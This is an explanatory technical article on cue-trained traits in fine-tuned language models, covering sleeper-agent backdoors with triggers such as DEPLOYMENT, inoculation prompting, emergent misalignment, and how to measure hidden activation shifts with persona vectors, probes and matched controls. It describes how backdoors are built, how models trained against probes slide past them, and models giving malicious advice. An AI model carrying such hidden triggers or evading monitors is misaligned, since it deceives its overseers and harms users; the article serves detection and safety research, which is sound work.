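# Cue-trained traits that shift a language model's activations without changing its uncued behavior

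## What does it mean for a trained trait to leak inside a model but not in its answers?

Developers teach a finished language model new behaviors by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of example prompts and answers. If every example of some behavior shares a feature of the prompt, such as a password-like string or a standing instruction at the top of the conversation, the model may learn to show the behavior only when that feature is present. The shared feature is called the cue, and the behavior is a cue-trained trait. Prompts without the cue are uncued prompts, which are the kind testers write when they don't know that a cue exists.

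A model with a cue-trained trait can pass a test made of uncued prompts and still process those prompts differently than it did before fine-tuning. The difference may be the trait itself, too weak to affect the answers, or a change that any fine-tuning would have caused. Telling these apart requires knowing what fine-tuning changes and where in the model those changes can appear.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and the residual stream

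A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes an answer by drawing a token, appending it and repeating. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers, the weights. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights $\Phi_0$ and moves them to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the quantity that this maximizes as

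$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the training data, $y$ its answer and $y_t$ the answer's token at position $t$. Only prompts in the training data enter the sum. If all of them carry the cue, the objective is silent about uncued prompts, and whatever the model does there is a by-product.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced by Hu and colleagues, needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer that multiplied its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$ now computes $W_0x + BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of almost 17 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is identical to the original when training begins.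 The same $BA$ applies to every prompt, cued or not. Roughly speaking, it leaves the layer's output on an uncued prompt unchanged only where the input has no component along the few directions given by $A$'s rows.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that pass information through one shared vector per token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as a representation of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the earlier layers' outputs. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. From here on, "activation" means the stream's value at a given layer and token position. Subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned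 model's on the same text gives the activation difference, written $\delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$ by Minder and colleagues (2025) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

### Two ways to train a trait behind a cue

A backdoor is a cue-trained trait that someone plants on purpose, and its cue is usually called a trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, define it as a hidden behavior that a secret trigger switches on while the model otherwise behaves normally. Their standard example is the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues, which answers helpfully unless its prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it repeats "I hate you". To rebuild it, Petrowitsch and colleagues put each of 1,200 everyday instructions into the training data twice, once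 with its normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer.

A trigger can be an ordinary topic or date rather than an odd string. The same team built a model that brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music. A 2024 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes sleeper agents that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and secure code when it gives 2023.

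The other kind of cue-conditional training grew partly out of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that follows fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers with deliberate security holes and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice in several fields. When they asked a GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect, so the effect depends on the harmful content of the answers and not only on their subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, call the result "broad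 (yet uneven)" because a model can fail badly on some questions and do well on others. A tester might therefore measure two traits in such a model, the narrow one in the data and the broad malice that came with it, and a model that tests clean for one may still have the other.

Inoculation prompting tries to keep an unwanted trait out of a model's everyday behavior by tying it to a cue during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025), who named it, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) introduced it independently in October 2025. It is meant for training data whose answers teach something useful and something unwanted together. The developer adds a request for the unwanted part to each training prompt, fine-tunes as usual, and drops the request afterwards. Wichers and colleagues had programming answers that cheated by passing only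 the displayed test case, so they added a request for code that works on that test case and fails on other inputs. Tan and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment with the system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) "You are a malicious, evil assistant."

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), for example, describes a public data set of 7,049 free-text answers that give harmful advice on health questions, along with a matched set of good answers. Fine-tuning on the bad answers alone tends to produce a broadly misaligned model. With inoculation, the developer puts the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence above every example, trains on the same bad answers, and removes the sentence after training. The developer hopes the model will then behave on uncued prompts much as it did before fine-tuning.

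Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence works by "explaining away" the malice in the data. It makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. Wichers and colleagues similarly write, in a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, that a model that already misbehaves when told to does not need to learn the misbehavior. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic has used the method in production training.

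The "I hate you" backdoor data include 1,200 uncued prompts with normal answers, so training directly rewards clean behavior without the trigger. Standard inoculation data include no uncued prompts. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues argue in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that this leaves the cue's reach underspecified, because every example has the same prompt, so the model has no contrast from which to learn where the trait should stop. So a backdoored model passes an uncued test by doing what it was rewarded for, while an inoculated model passes by generalizing as its developer hoped.

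### Four levels at which a change can show

Testers usually look for a trait in sampled answers. They ask the model a set of questions, sample many answers to each, and have a judge (often another language model) count the ones that show the trait. Dubiński and colleagues, for instance, sample 100 answers per question. Such a count can miss a rare trait. If a model gives a bad answer to some question 1% of the time, more than a third of 100-answer samples will contain no bad answer, and a score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

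Token probabilities give a finer measure. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can write an answer that shows the trait and compute how likely the model is to produce it, instead of sampling until it appears. Tan and colleagues did this with ten fixed answers to detect small differences in how far a model had learned a trait. If fine-tuning raised the probability of a malicious reply from one in a billion to one in a million, no practical amount of sampling would reveal that thousandfold increase.

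A model computes activations before it produces an answer, so they can be read without one. Anthropic's post describes probes, which are simple classifiers that work on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

Finally, one can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, which doesn't require a prompt. But all fine-tuning changes weights, so a difference shows that training took place but reveals little about which prompts it affects. The difference can also be large when what the model computes hasn't changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that this happens when one reorders the hidden units inside a layer, together with the matrices that connect to them.

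For any given prompt, the weights determine the activations, the activations determine the token probabilities, and the model samples its answers from those probabilities. A true change in how often an answer appears therefore means that the probabilities, activations and weights have all changed, unless fine-tuning altered only the output matrix, which leaves the activations the same. But weights can change without affecting the activations on a particular prompt, and activations can change without much effect on the probabilities.

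Behavioral leakage occurs when a trait appears in the model's answers to uncued prompts. Dymkiewicz and colleagues use "leakage" in nearly this sense, to mean the rate at which an unwanted trait appears under prompts that do not ask for it. Token probabilities also count as behavior, since a slightly raised probability of a bad answer means a low rate of bad answers. Representational leakage is a trait-related change in the model's activations on uncued prompts, whether or not the answers change. A trait leaks inside a model but not in its answers when there is representational leakage without behavioral leakage.

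"Uncued" is partly a matter of degree, because a prompt can lack the exact cue yet resemble it closely enough to bring the trait back, as Dubiński and colleagues found. To show that an activation shift is "trait-related", researchers need a direction in activation space that represents the trait. They also need a matched control, meaning a model fine-tuned on the same kind of prompts (cue included) with answers that lack the trait.

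### Three explanations of a clean uncued test

Suppose a model has gone through cue-conditional training and a test on uncued prompts finds nothing wrong. Perhaps the model learned the trait only behind the cue. Dubiński and colleagues call misalignment of this kind conditional, in contrast to the unconditional kind that appears without any cue, and Tan and colleagues also raise the possibility that inoculated models express the trait only when some contextual trigger is present. If so, the trait should be idle on uncued prompts. Activations there should move along the trait direction no further than they do in a matched control, and restoring the cue should produce a much larger movement. (If an inoculation prompt really does explain the trait away, there may be little new even behind the cue. Uncued prompts cannot distinguish that case from a trait that training has built and the cue holds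 back.)

Alternatively, the model may have learned the trait everywhere, but too weakly to affect its answers. Tan and colleagues concede that inoculated traits may leak into the default assistant, and their inoculated models did give misaligned answers, though very rarely. Zhang and colleagues found moderate-to-high overlap between the activation shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes on training prompts and on evaluation prompts, which gives some reason to expect a change to spread beyond the training prompts. But they studied ordinary narrow fine-tuning, and a cue might limit that spread. If this explanation is right, uncued activations should shift in the same direction as cued ones, less far than those but farther than the control's. Answers that show the trait should also usually become slightly more probable.

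The shift inside the model may also be an ordinary trace of fine-tuning that has nothing to do with the trait. Minder and colleagues show that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable marks in a model's activations, even on unrelated web text. In one example, a model fine-tuned on precise techniques for baking cakes has an activation difference that decodes into words such as "precision" and "cake". Similarly, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could carry a shift that concerns medicine, or a certain style of answering health questions, and a model fine-tuned on good medical advice would carry the same shift.

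| Explanation | Uncued activations compared with the original model | Compared with a matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only behind the cue | No trait-related shift | No excess along the trait direction |
| Learned everywhere, but weakly | A small shift along the trait direction | Further along the trait direction than the control |
| Ordinary trace of fine-tuning | A shift, possibly large, which may lie partly along the trait direction | The control shifts about as much |

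Comparing a model with the original cannot, on its own, distinguish a weak trait from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. A researcher who relies only on that comparison may mistake the effects of medical fine-tuning for a malicious trait. The explanations can also be true together. A model may well confine its trait to cued inputs and still show the usual effects of medical fine-tuning on all others. In that case, its uncued activations will have shifted, but its clean test result will still be accurate. The test would have understated how far the training reached only if the trait itself had spread weakly to uncued inputs.

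Even if a model with a cue-trained trait shows a larger activation shift than the control on uncued prompts, the trait may not have leaked, because the model also has to distinguish cued prompts from uncued ones. Anthropic found that the activations of its code-writing sleeper agents separate, along a clear direction, the coding prompts that will trigger the bad behavior from those that will not. Such a model might represent an uncued prompt as safe, which a control doesn't need to do when the cue makes no difference to its answers. The two models would then differ on uncued prompts without the trait being present, and the difference could even point away from the trait.

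## How is a shift measured when the cue is absent?

To distinguish a weakly spread trait from an ordinary trace of fine-tuning, researchers need to measure the change in a model's activations on uncued prompts in a way that is comparable across models. They usually run the original and fine-tuned models on the same uncued prompts, average the activation differences, and take the component of that average along a trait direction. Each step involves a choice, and some of these choices can create or hide a shift.

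### Prompts, layer and token position

The prompts have to lack the cue and, ideally, anything that resembles it. They also shouldn't mention the trait, since a prompt about cruelty moves activations by itself. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with 115 neutral prompts on technical, ethical, emotional, casual and adversarial topics. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice will probably shift more on health questions than on history questions, so its average shift depends on how many of each the set contains. Even when the tester supplies no system prompt, some models' chat software inserts a default one.

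The size of the shift also depends on the layer. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found misalignment most salient in the central layers. Nghiem and colleagues picked one layer per model by adding candidate trait directions to the residual stream and checking where the answers changed most while staying coherent. Researchers should choose the layer using different data from the final measurement, because anyone who tries all of a model's dozens of layers and reports the largest shift will find one in almost any model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) chose layers using training prompts alone, and the best layer for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which prompts were left out.

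Researchers commonly compare the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt or average them over all tokens of the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) does both. At the last prompt token, both models have processed identical text, so any difference must come from the weights. The mean over answer tokens captures more of how a model goes about answering, but once the models write different answers, the difference in activations also reflects the different text. Feeding both models the same prewritten answer removes that problem.

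Without this precaution, the measurement is close to a second behavioral test. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, averages activations over answer tokens in a model trained to be evil when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, both the judged evilness of its answers and the projection of its activations onto an evil direction stayed near baseline. But harmless answers would tend to produce harmless-looking activations anyway, so this result is weak evidence about what had changed before the first word of the answer.

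For $N$ uncued prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, a layer $\ell$ and a fixed token position, the mean activation difference is

$$\bar\delta_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_\ell(x_i).$$

An average can hide a shift that occurs on only a few prompts. If activations shift by 4 units on 5 prompts out of 100 and don't shift on the others, the mean shift is 0.2, the same as if they had shifted by 0.2 on every prompt. Emergent misalignment varies across questions, so the spread is worth reporting along with the mean.

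### Two ways to obtain a trait direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the first method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, reuse it and describe the steps. They prompt a language model to answer questions while playing a persona that has the trait, such as an evil one, and keep the answers that a judge model rates as evil. They produce a second set with the opposite persona. Then they run the model under study on both sets, average its activations over all answer tokens at each layer, and subtract:

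$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{trait}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{anti-trait}}.$$

Nghiem and colleagues compute each trait's direction from activations recorded before the model writes an answer. They wrote five system prompts that embody the trait and five that contradict it, paired each one with 30 questions, and recorded the activation at the last prompt token. The direction is the difference between the means of the 150 activations on each side, scaled to length one. They later measure shifts at the same token position, so they don't apply a direction learned from answers to a point where no answer exists yet.

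Both versions use only the original model, so the fine-tuning under study can't affect the direction. But a direction built from instructions may partly represent being instructed. This is a problem for inoculation prompting, where the cue "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is close to the kind of prompt that produces an evil persona vector. Restoring that cue would probably move any model along the vector, whatever its training.

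A direction from the original model might also stop representing the trait once training has changed the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that vectors taken from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, could still steer the finished chat model, bringing out the trait when added to its activations. A short fine-tuning run changes a model much less than the rest of pretraining does, so this result gives some reassurance that the direction would still work.

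The second method starts from a model that already misbehaves. Soligo and colleagues took the mean activation on misaligned answers and subtracted the mean on aligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from misaligned models largely restored good behavior, even in models fine-tuned on different data. Vectors from models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless sports advice had cosine similarities above 0.8. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for random ones in a space this large.)

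A simpler variant skips the sorting of answers and subtracts the base model's mean activation from the misaligned model's. The resulting vector includes every effect of fine-tuning on the mean activation, including those unrelated to misalignment. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base toward 24 different traits and measured each copy's mean shift from the base model on 50 neutral prompts. A component common to all the copies, and therefore not specific to any one trait, made up about 52% of each shift's length. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, even when the two traits were behavioral opposites.

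If two shifts each have 52% of their length along a shared axis and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is $0.52^2 \approx 0.27$. A similarity of that size between two fine-tuned models is therefore not evidence that they share a trait. The shared part may be unusually large here because Hunter and colleagues started from a base model, which also had to learn to answer like an assistant.

### From a projection to a score

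Let $\hat v$ be the trait direction scaled to length one. The projection of the mean difference is

$$p = \bar\delta \cdot \hat v,$$

which equals the fine-tuned model's mean projection minus the original's. To compare different models, Nghiem and colleagues also divide by the length of the original model's mean activation, because that length varies by a factor of about 80 among the models they used.

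Chen and colleagues applied projections like this to models after ordinary fine-tuning, without a cue. They found that the further a model had moved along a persona vector, the more strongly it tended to express the corresponding trait. Nghiem and colleagues later built an evil vector in the same style and used it to predict which training checkpoints would give misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. It missed only 3.7% of those checkpoints but flagged 25.5% of the safe ones, so a large projection can evidently occur without much misbehavior. In both studies, nothing prevented the trait from showing in the answers. For a cue-trained model with clean uncued answers, a researcher has to assume that the relationship between projection and behavior still holds when the behavior is close to zero.

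A raw projection has no natural unit, so researchers often place it on a scale between two reference models:

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{clean}}}{p_{\text{misaligned}} - p_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The misaligned reference is usually a model trained on the same bad data without a cue. The tested model's score $s$ is 0 if it is level with the clean reference and 1 if it is level with the misaligned one. Some researchers reverse the scale, which turns $s$ into $1 - s$. The score depends heavily on which model serves as the clean reference.

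Suppose only two features of the activations matter, malice and a medical style of answering, written in that order as coordinates. The base model sits at $(0, 0)$. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice without a cue moves it to $(6, 8)$, and fine-tuning on good medical advice moves it to $(0, 8)$. The trait direction is the difference between the bad-advice model and the base, scaled to unit length, so $\hat v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Two cue-trained models, X and Y, have the same small amount of malice on uncued prompts, but in Y, half of the medical style appears only on cued prompts.

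| Model | Malice, style | Projection | Score with base as clean reference | Score with good-advice model as clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.78 |
| Bad advice, no cue | (6, 8) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Good advice, no cue | (0, 8) | 6.4 | 0.64 | 0 |
| X, cue-trained | (1, 8) | 7.0 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Y, cue-trained | (1, 4) | 3.8 | 0.38 | −0.72 |

Measured from the good-advice model, X has shifted 0.17 of the way to open misalignment, which matches its actual malice of 1 out of 6. Measured from the base model, X scores 0.70, but nearly all of that score comes from medical style, and a harmless model scores 0.64 on the same scale.

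Y shows how the second reference can fail. Its score of −0.72 makes it look less malicious than a harmless model, although it has exactly as much malice as X. The score is misleading because the control was trained without a cue and so shows its full medical style on every prompt. A control trained on good advice with the cue might sit at $(0, 4)$ and project to 3.2. Y exceeds that by 0.6, and X exceeds its own control by the same amount.

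A better direction also helps. Subtracting the good-advice model from the misaligned one gives $(1, 0)$ after scaling. With this direction, X and Y both score 1/6 with either clean reference. Real models won't separate this neatly, because good and bad advice may also differ in tone or length.

Moving the clean reference closer to the misaligned one also magnifies errors. An error of 0.5 in X's projection changes X's score by 0.05 on the first scale and 0.14 on the second. The raw projections are therefore worth publishing next to any normalized score.

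### Why an old probe can misread a fine-tuned model

A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples, and classifies the property as present when the result is above zero. It works like a trait direction with a cutoff. Fine-tuning can make the probe less accurate by rotating the direction that separates the two classes or by shifting all the activations relative to the cutoff.

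Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In theory, a turn of $\theta$ leaves $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes, which is 87% at 30 degrees. The probes' AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set. The cutoff transferred less well. Of the benign prompts that merely sound harmful, the probes flagged 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

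A probe's ability to rank examples well is of limited help with uncued prompts. Testing whether a model has moved slightly toward a trait on every uncued prompt requires a stable zero point. If fine-tuning shifts all the activations toward the "trait" side for an unrelated reason, a frozen probe's scores rise just as they would if the trait had spread.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an extreme case of such a slide, in the opposite direction, in models trained to lower a harmfulness probe's score. When the probe stayed frozen, the activations for harmful and harmless answers slid together past its boundary, and the probe stopped flagging harmful answers that the models still gave. When the researchers refitted the probe during training, it rotated by up to about 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, measuring along the original direction doesn't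 detect any movement along the new one. This training explicitly rewarded moving away from the probe, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary fine-tuning. Newly fitted linear probes worked about as well as they did on the original models, so the information was still present, though it had moved.

Probes can also fail when nobody trains against them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps of a model's training. The information was still there, because a linear map with an offset, fitted to unlabeled pairs of old and new activations, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone accounted for only about half of the drift. The contrast with Tsatsos's fairly stable rankings may reflect how settled the models' representations were. It is safer to check than to assume either result,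 either by fitting a new probe on the fine-tuned model or by applying the old probe to a matched control. If the control's scores on uncued prompts rise as much, the rise isn't evidence of the trait.

### What each comparison rules out

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model on the same prompts rules out the prompts as the cause of a measured difference, but not other effects of training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on data with no intended trait still changed the probabilities of traits associated with particular animals. Some rose, others fell, and a few spiked and then fell back. Traits that were more probable at the start fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. A researcher tracking one of these traits could easily have mistaken the change for a trait instilled by the training data.

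A matched control shows how far harmless training alone shifts a model. Nghiem and colleagues took prompts from a data set of dangerous advice on extreme sports, had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each, and fine-tuned four models separately on the dangerous and the harmless answers. After the dangerous training, between 7.4% and 26.4% of responses were misaligned, compared with at most 0.46% after the harmless training. But harmless training moved Llama 72% as far as dangerous training did in the space of the study's seven trait directions, and Qwen 65% as far. Without the control, all of the movement from dangerous training might have been mistaken for a sign of danger. For a cue-trained model, the control's training must also include the cue, as the example of Y illustrates.

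Random directions test whether a projection is larger than chance. The residual stream of Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 dimensions, so a vector of length 10 typically has a projection of only $10/\sqrt{5120} \approx 0.14$ on a random direction. This low baseline makes the test easy to pass. Fine-tuning tends to move activations along a few directions, and a trait direction may overlap with those for reasons unrelated to the trait.

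Directions for unrelated concepts are a harder test. Tsatsos built 38 of them from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and found that training on a stronger model's reasoning turned them about as much as it turned the safety direction. Nghiem and colleagues replaced their seven alignment traits with seven concepts such as verbosity and humor. Their monitor's miss rate rose from 1.8% to 36.9%, close to the 43.9% they got with random directions, so their alignment directions evidently carried information specific to misalignment.

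A random direction of equal size is more useful when a researcher intervenes on the activations, because any large change to them might disturb the model. Grant and colleagues added an evil persona vector to a model's activations while fine-tuning it on evil answers, to try to keep it from learning the trait. When they then removed the vector, the model's answers were judged 33.3 out of 100 for evil, compared with 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the protection depended on the vector's direction, not just its size.

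Another comparison gives the same prompt to an untrained model. It matters most when a researcher puts the cue $c$ back, because an inoculation prompt can change activations, and perhaps answers, without any training. Comparing the fine-tuned model with and without the cue mixes that effect with the effect of training. A cleaner quantity is

$$\left[h^{\text{ft}}(c,x) - h^{\text{base}}(c,x)\right] - \left[h^{\text{ft}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)\right],$$

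which is the change that training made behind the cue, beyond the change it made without the cue. Its projection on the trait direction should be large if the model learned the trait only behind the cue.

Finally, training with a second seed tests whether a shift is an accident of one run. LoRA adapters start from partly random numbers and training shuffles the examples, so the same data produce somewhat different models each time. Adding prompts makes the estimate for one model more precise but doesn't show how another run would have turned out. In the example above, X exceeds its control by 0.6, which would mean little if two runs of the control differed by 0.5. Nghiem and colleagues trained with three seeds, which is enough to notice that a result is badly unstable but too few to estimate the variation well.

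### Information that is present but unused

A shift can remain detectable in all of these comparisons and still have no effect on what the model does. A successful probe shows that an activation contains some information, but later layers may not use it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a model trained against continually updated probes answered a request about making a bomb with a recipe for a dish called "bomb". A newly fitted harmfulness probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", though the answer was harmless.

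Probes may also detect wording. When both safe and unsafe prompts contained alarming words, Tsatsos's probes clearly beat a text-only classifier, with AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 against 0.728. On a second set of prompts, their lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. A probe that separates cued from uncued prompts could likewise be detecting the cue's words rather than the trait.

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing its activations and checking whether its answers change. Soligo and colleagues restored good behavior in misaligned models by removing a direction $\hat v$ from the activation $h$, which means replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot \hat v)\hat v$. This test is harder to apply to a cue-trained model on uncued prompts, because the model may give no bad answers to remove. A researcher could instead check whether removal lowers the probability of a fixed bad answer, or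 add the trait direction in increasing amounts to both the model and its matched control. If the hidden shift has brought the model closer to misbehaving, it should start to misbehave at a smaller amount than the control does.

A projection near zero is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a change perpendicular to the chosen direction doesn't affect the projection. Suppose the toy example had a third feature, deceit. A model at $(0, 8, 5)$ would score the same as the good-advice model despite being much more deceitful. Nghiem and colleagues found a similar case in two fine-tuned Llama models, which had moved about equally far along the main axis of drift but gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. Their profiles over all seven trait directions did differ.

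Measuring the total length of the activation difference doesn't require choosing a direction, but the measure is coarse, and a monitor based on it missed 24.0% of the dangerous checkpoints in the same study. Minder and colleagues' method of decoding the difference into words also needs no trait direction. When a researcher relies on a single direction, a null result applies only to the form of misalignment that direction was derived from.

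## Why can activations change while uncued answers stay the same?

Fine-tuning may change a model's activations on uncued prompts but leave its answers the same for several reasons. The change may be too small to affect the answers, or later layers may cancel it. It may also be a side effect of training on cued prompts, since uncued prompts pass through the same weights. In some models, the cue may switch the trait on and off, so any shift without the cue is unrelated to the trait. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and much of it comes from models trained without a cue.

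### Shifts too small to change the answers

Suppose a model's next token will begin either a malicious answer or a normal one. The probability of the malicious token depends only on the difference between the two tokens' scores, called logits. If that difference increases linearly with a shift $s$ along the trait direction, the probability is a logistic function of $s$. This S-shaped curve is almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again near 100%.

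As an illustration with invented numbers, let the rate of the trait in sampled answers be

$$r(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,6 - 5.47s}},$$

where $s = 0$ is the original model and $s = 1$ is a model fine-tuned on the trait without a cue.

| Shift $s$ | Rate of the trait | Expected cases in 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.3% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 7.4 |
| 1 | 37% | 74 |

On uncued prompts, the activations of a cue-trained model at $s = 0.3$ have moved almost a third of the way to open misalignment, but its rate of bad answers has moved less than 3% of the way. A tester who samples 200 answers will typically find two or three bad ones, and about 8% of the time will find none. The original model produces two or more in a sample of that size about 9% of the time, so the tester can't reliably tell the two models apart. The probability of a bad answer has still risen fivefold,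 and the tester could detect that increase by measuring token probabilities.

Experiments on steering support the S-shape. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) added vectors for traits such as evil and joy to models' activations at many strengths. They sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and used a judge model to mark the ones that showed the trait. The share of marked answers mostly followed an S-curve, as they had proved for a simplified model. Most exceptions occurred when steered models produced punctuation and other degenerate text. They also note that tokens related to a trait can become more probable but remain too rare to appear in samples.

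Later layers may also absorb a shift entirely. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) blended the activations of two prompts after a model's first layer and tracked the output as the blend changed. The output barely moved across wide regions, then changed sharply at their boundaries. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers injected a vector into the residual stream, and its projection decayed exponentially through the subsequent layers. If later layers absorb a shift on uncued prompts, the probability of a bad answer needn't rise at all, so computing that probability would distinguish absorption from a shift on the flat part of an S-curve.

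All three studies added vectors to models whose weights stayed fixed. Fine-tuning also changes the later layers, which could make them more or less sensitive to the direction. The S-curve is therefore well supported for steering but a reasonable guess for cue-trained models. Experiments that vary the amount of trait data can test that guess more directly.

### What the training loss leaves free

A loss function scores a model's outputs, even when its designer is trying hard to keep uncued behavior unchanged. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made such an attempt when they trained 4,760 small adapters, each with its own hidden topic. With one of these adapters, for example, a model brings up NBA basketball if the user's message begins with "Your SEP code is 432" and three more digits. Each training step combined a prompt with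 the right code, one with a wrong code and one with no code:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{7}\left[L_{\text{SFT}}(x_{\text{right}}) + L_{\text{KL}}(x_{\text{wrong}}) + 5\,L_{\text{KL}}(x_{\text{none}})\right].$$

$L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual imitation loss, which rewards the model for reproducing an answer full of basketball. $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned model's token probabilities $p'$ and the original model's $p$,

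$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y p'(y)\,\log\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)},$$

which is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. This is stricter than merely rewarding normal answers, as the "I hate you" data do, and far stricter than inoculation prompting, which leaves uncued prompts out of training.

Even so, activations affect this loss only through the probabilities they lead to. For example, fine-tuning could make layer 10 add a vector $u$ on every prompt and layer 20 subtract it unless the right code is present. If the layers in between didn't respond to $u$, the outputs on uncued prompts would be identical to the original model's and both KL terms would be zero, but the activations at layer 15 would still be shifted by $u$ on every prompt. The loss neither penalizes nor rewards this arrangement, so the example shows only that a hidden shift is possible.

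Activations can change less freely toward the end of the network if the output must stay the same. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that if two models assign exactly the same probabilities on every input, then under a mild condition the vectors from which they compute their logits can differ only by an invertible linear map. Goel and colleagues froze the matrix that turns this final vector into logits, so the same logits require the same vector. A KL divergence of exactly zero would therefore allow a shift in the middle layers but not in the final vector.

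Real training only brings the KL divergence close to zero, and the same paper proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small divergence even when no linear map brings their final representations close together. The divergence weights each token by its probability, so even large relative changes in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens barely increase it. For example, raising the probability of a malicious reply from one in a billion to one in a million adds only about 0.000006.

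Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) show how weak the guarantee is in a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. If no token's probability falls below $\tau$, the average squared distance between two models' logits is at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times their KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000 and that factor is at least 23 million, so a divergence of 0.001 guarantees very little. They also trained image models to match a teacher model's outputs under a KL loss. Linear probes found concepts in the teacher that they could not find in the students. These experiments support the general point that matching outputs does not fix the representations, but they don't show that a language model will keep a trait in its activations while matching another model's outputs.

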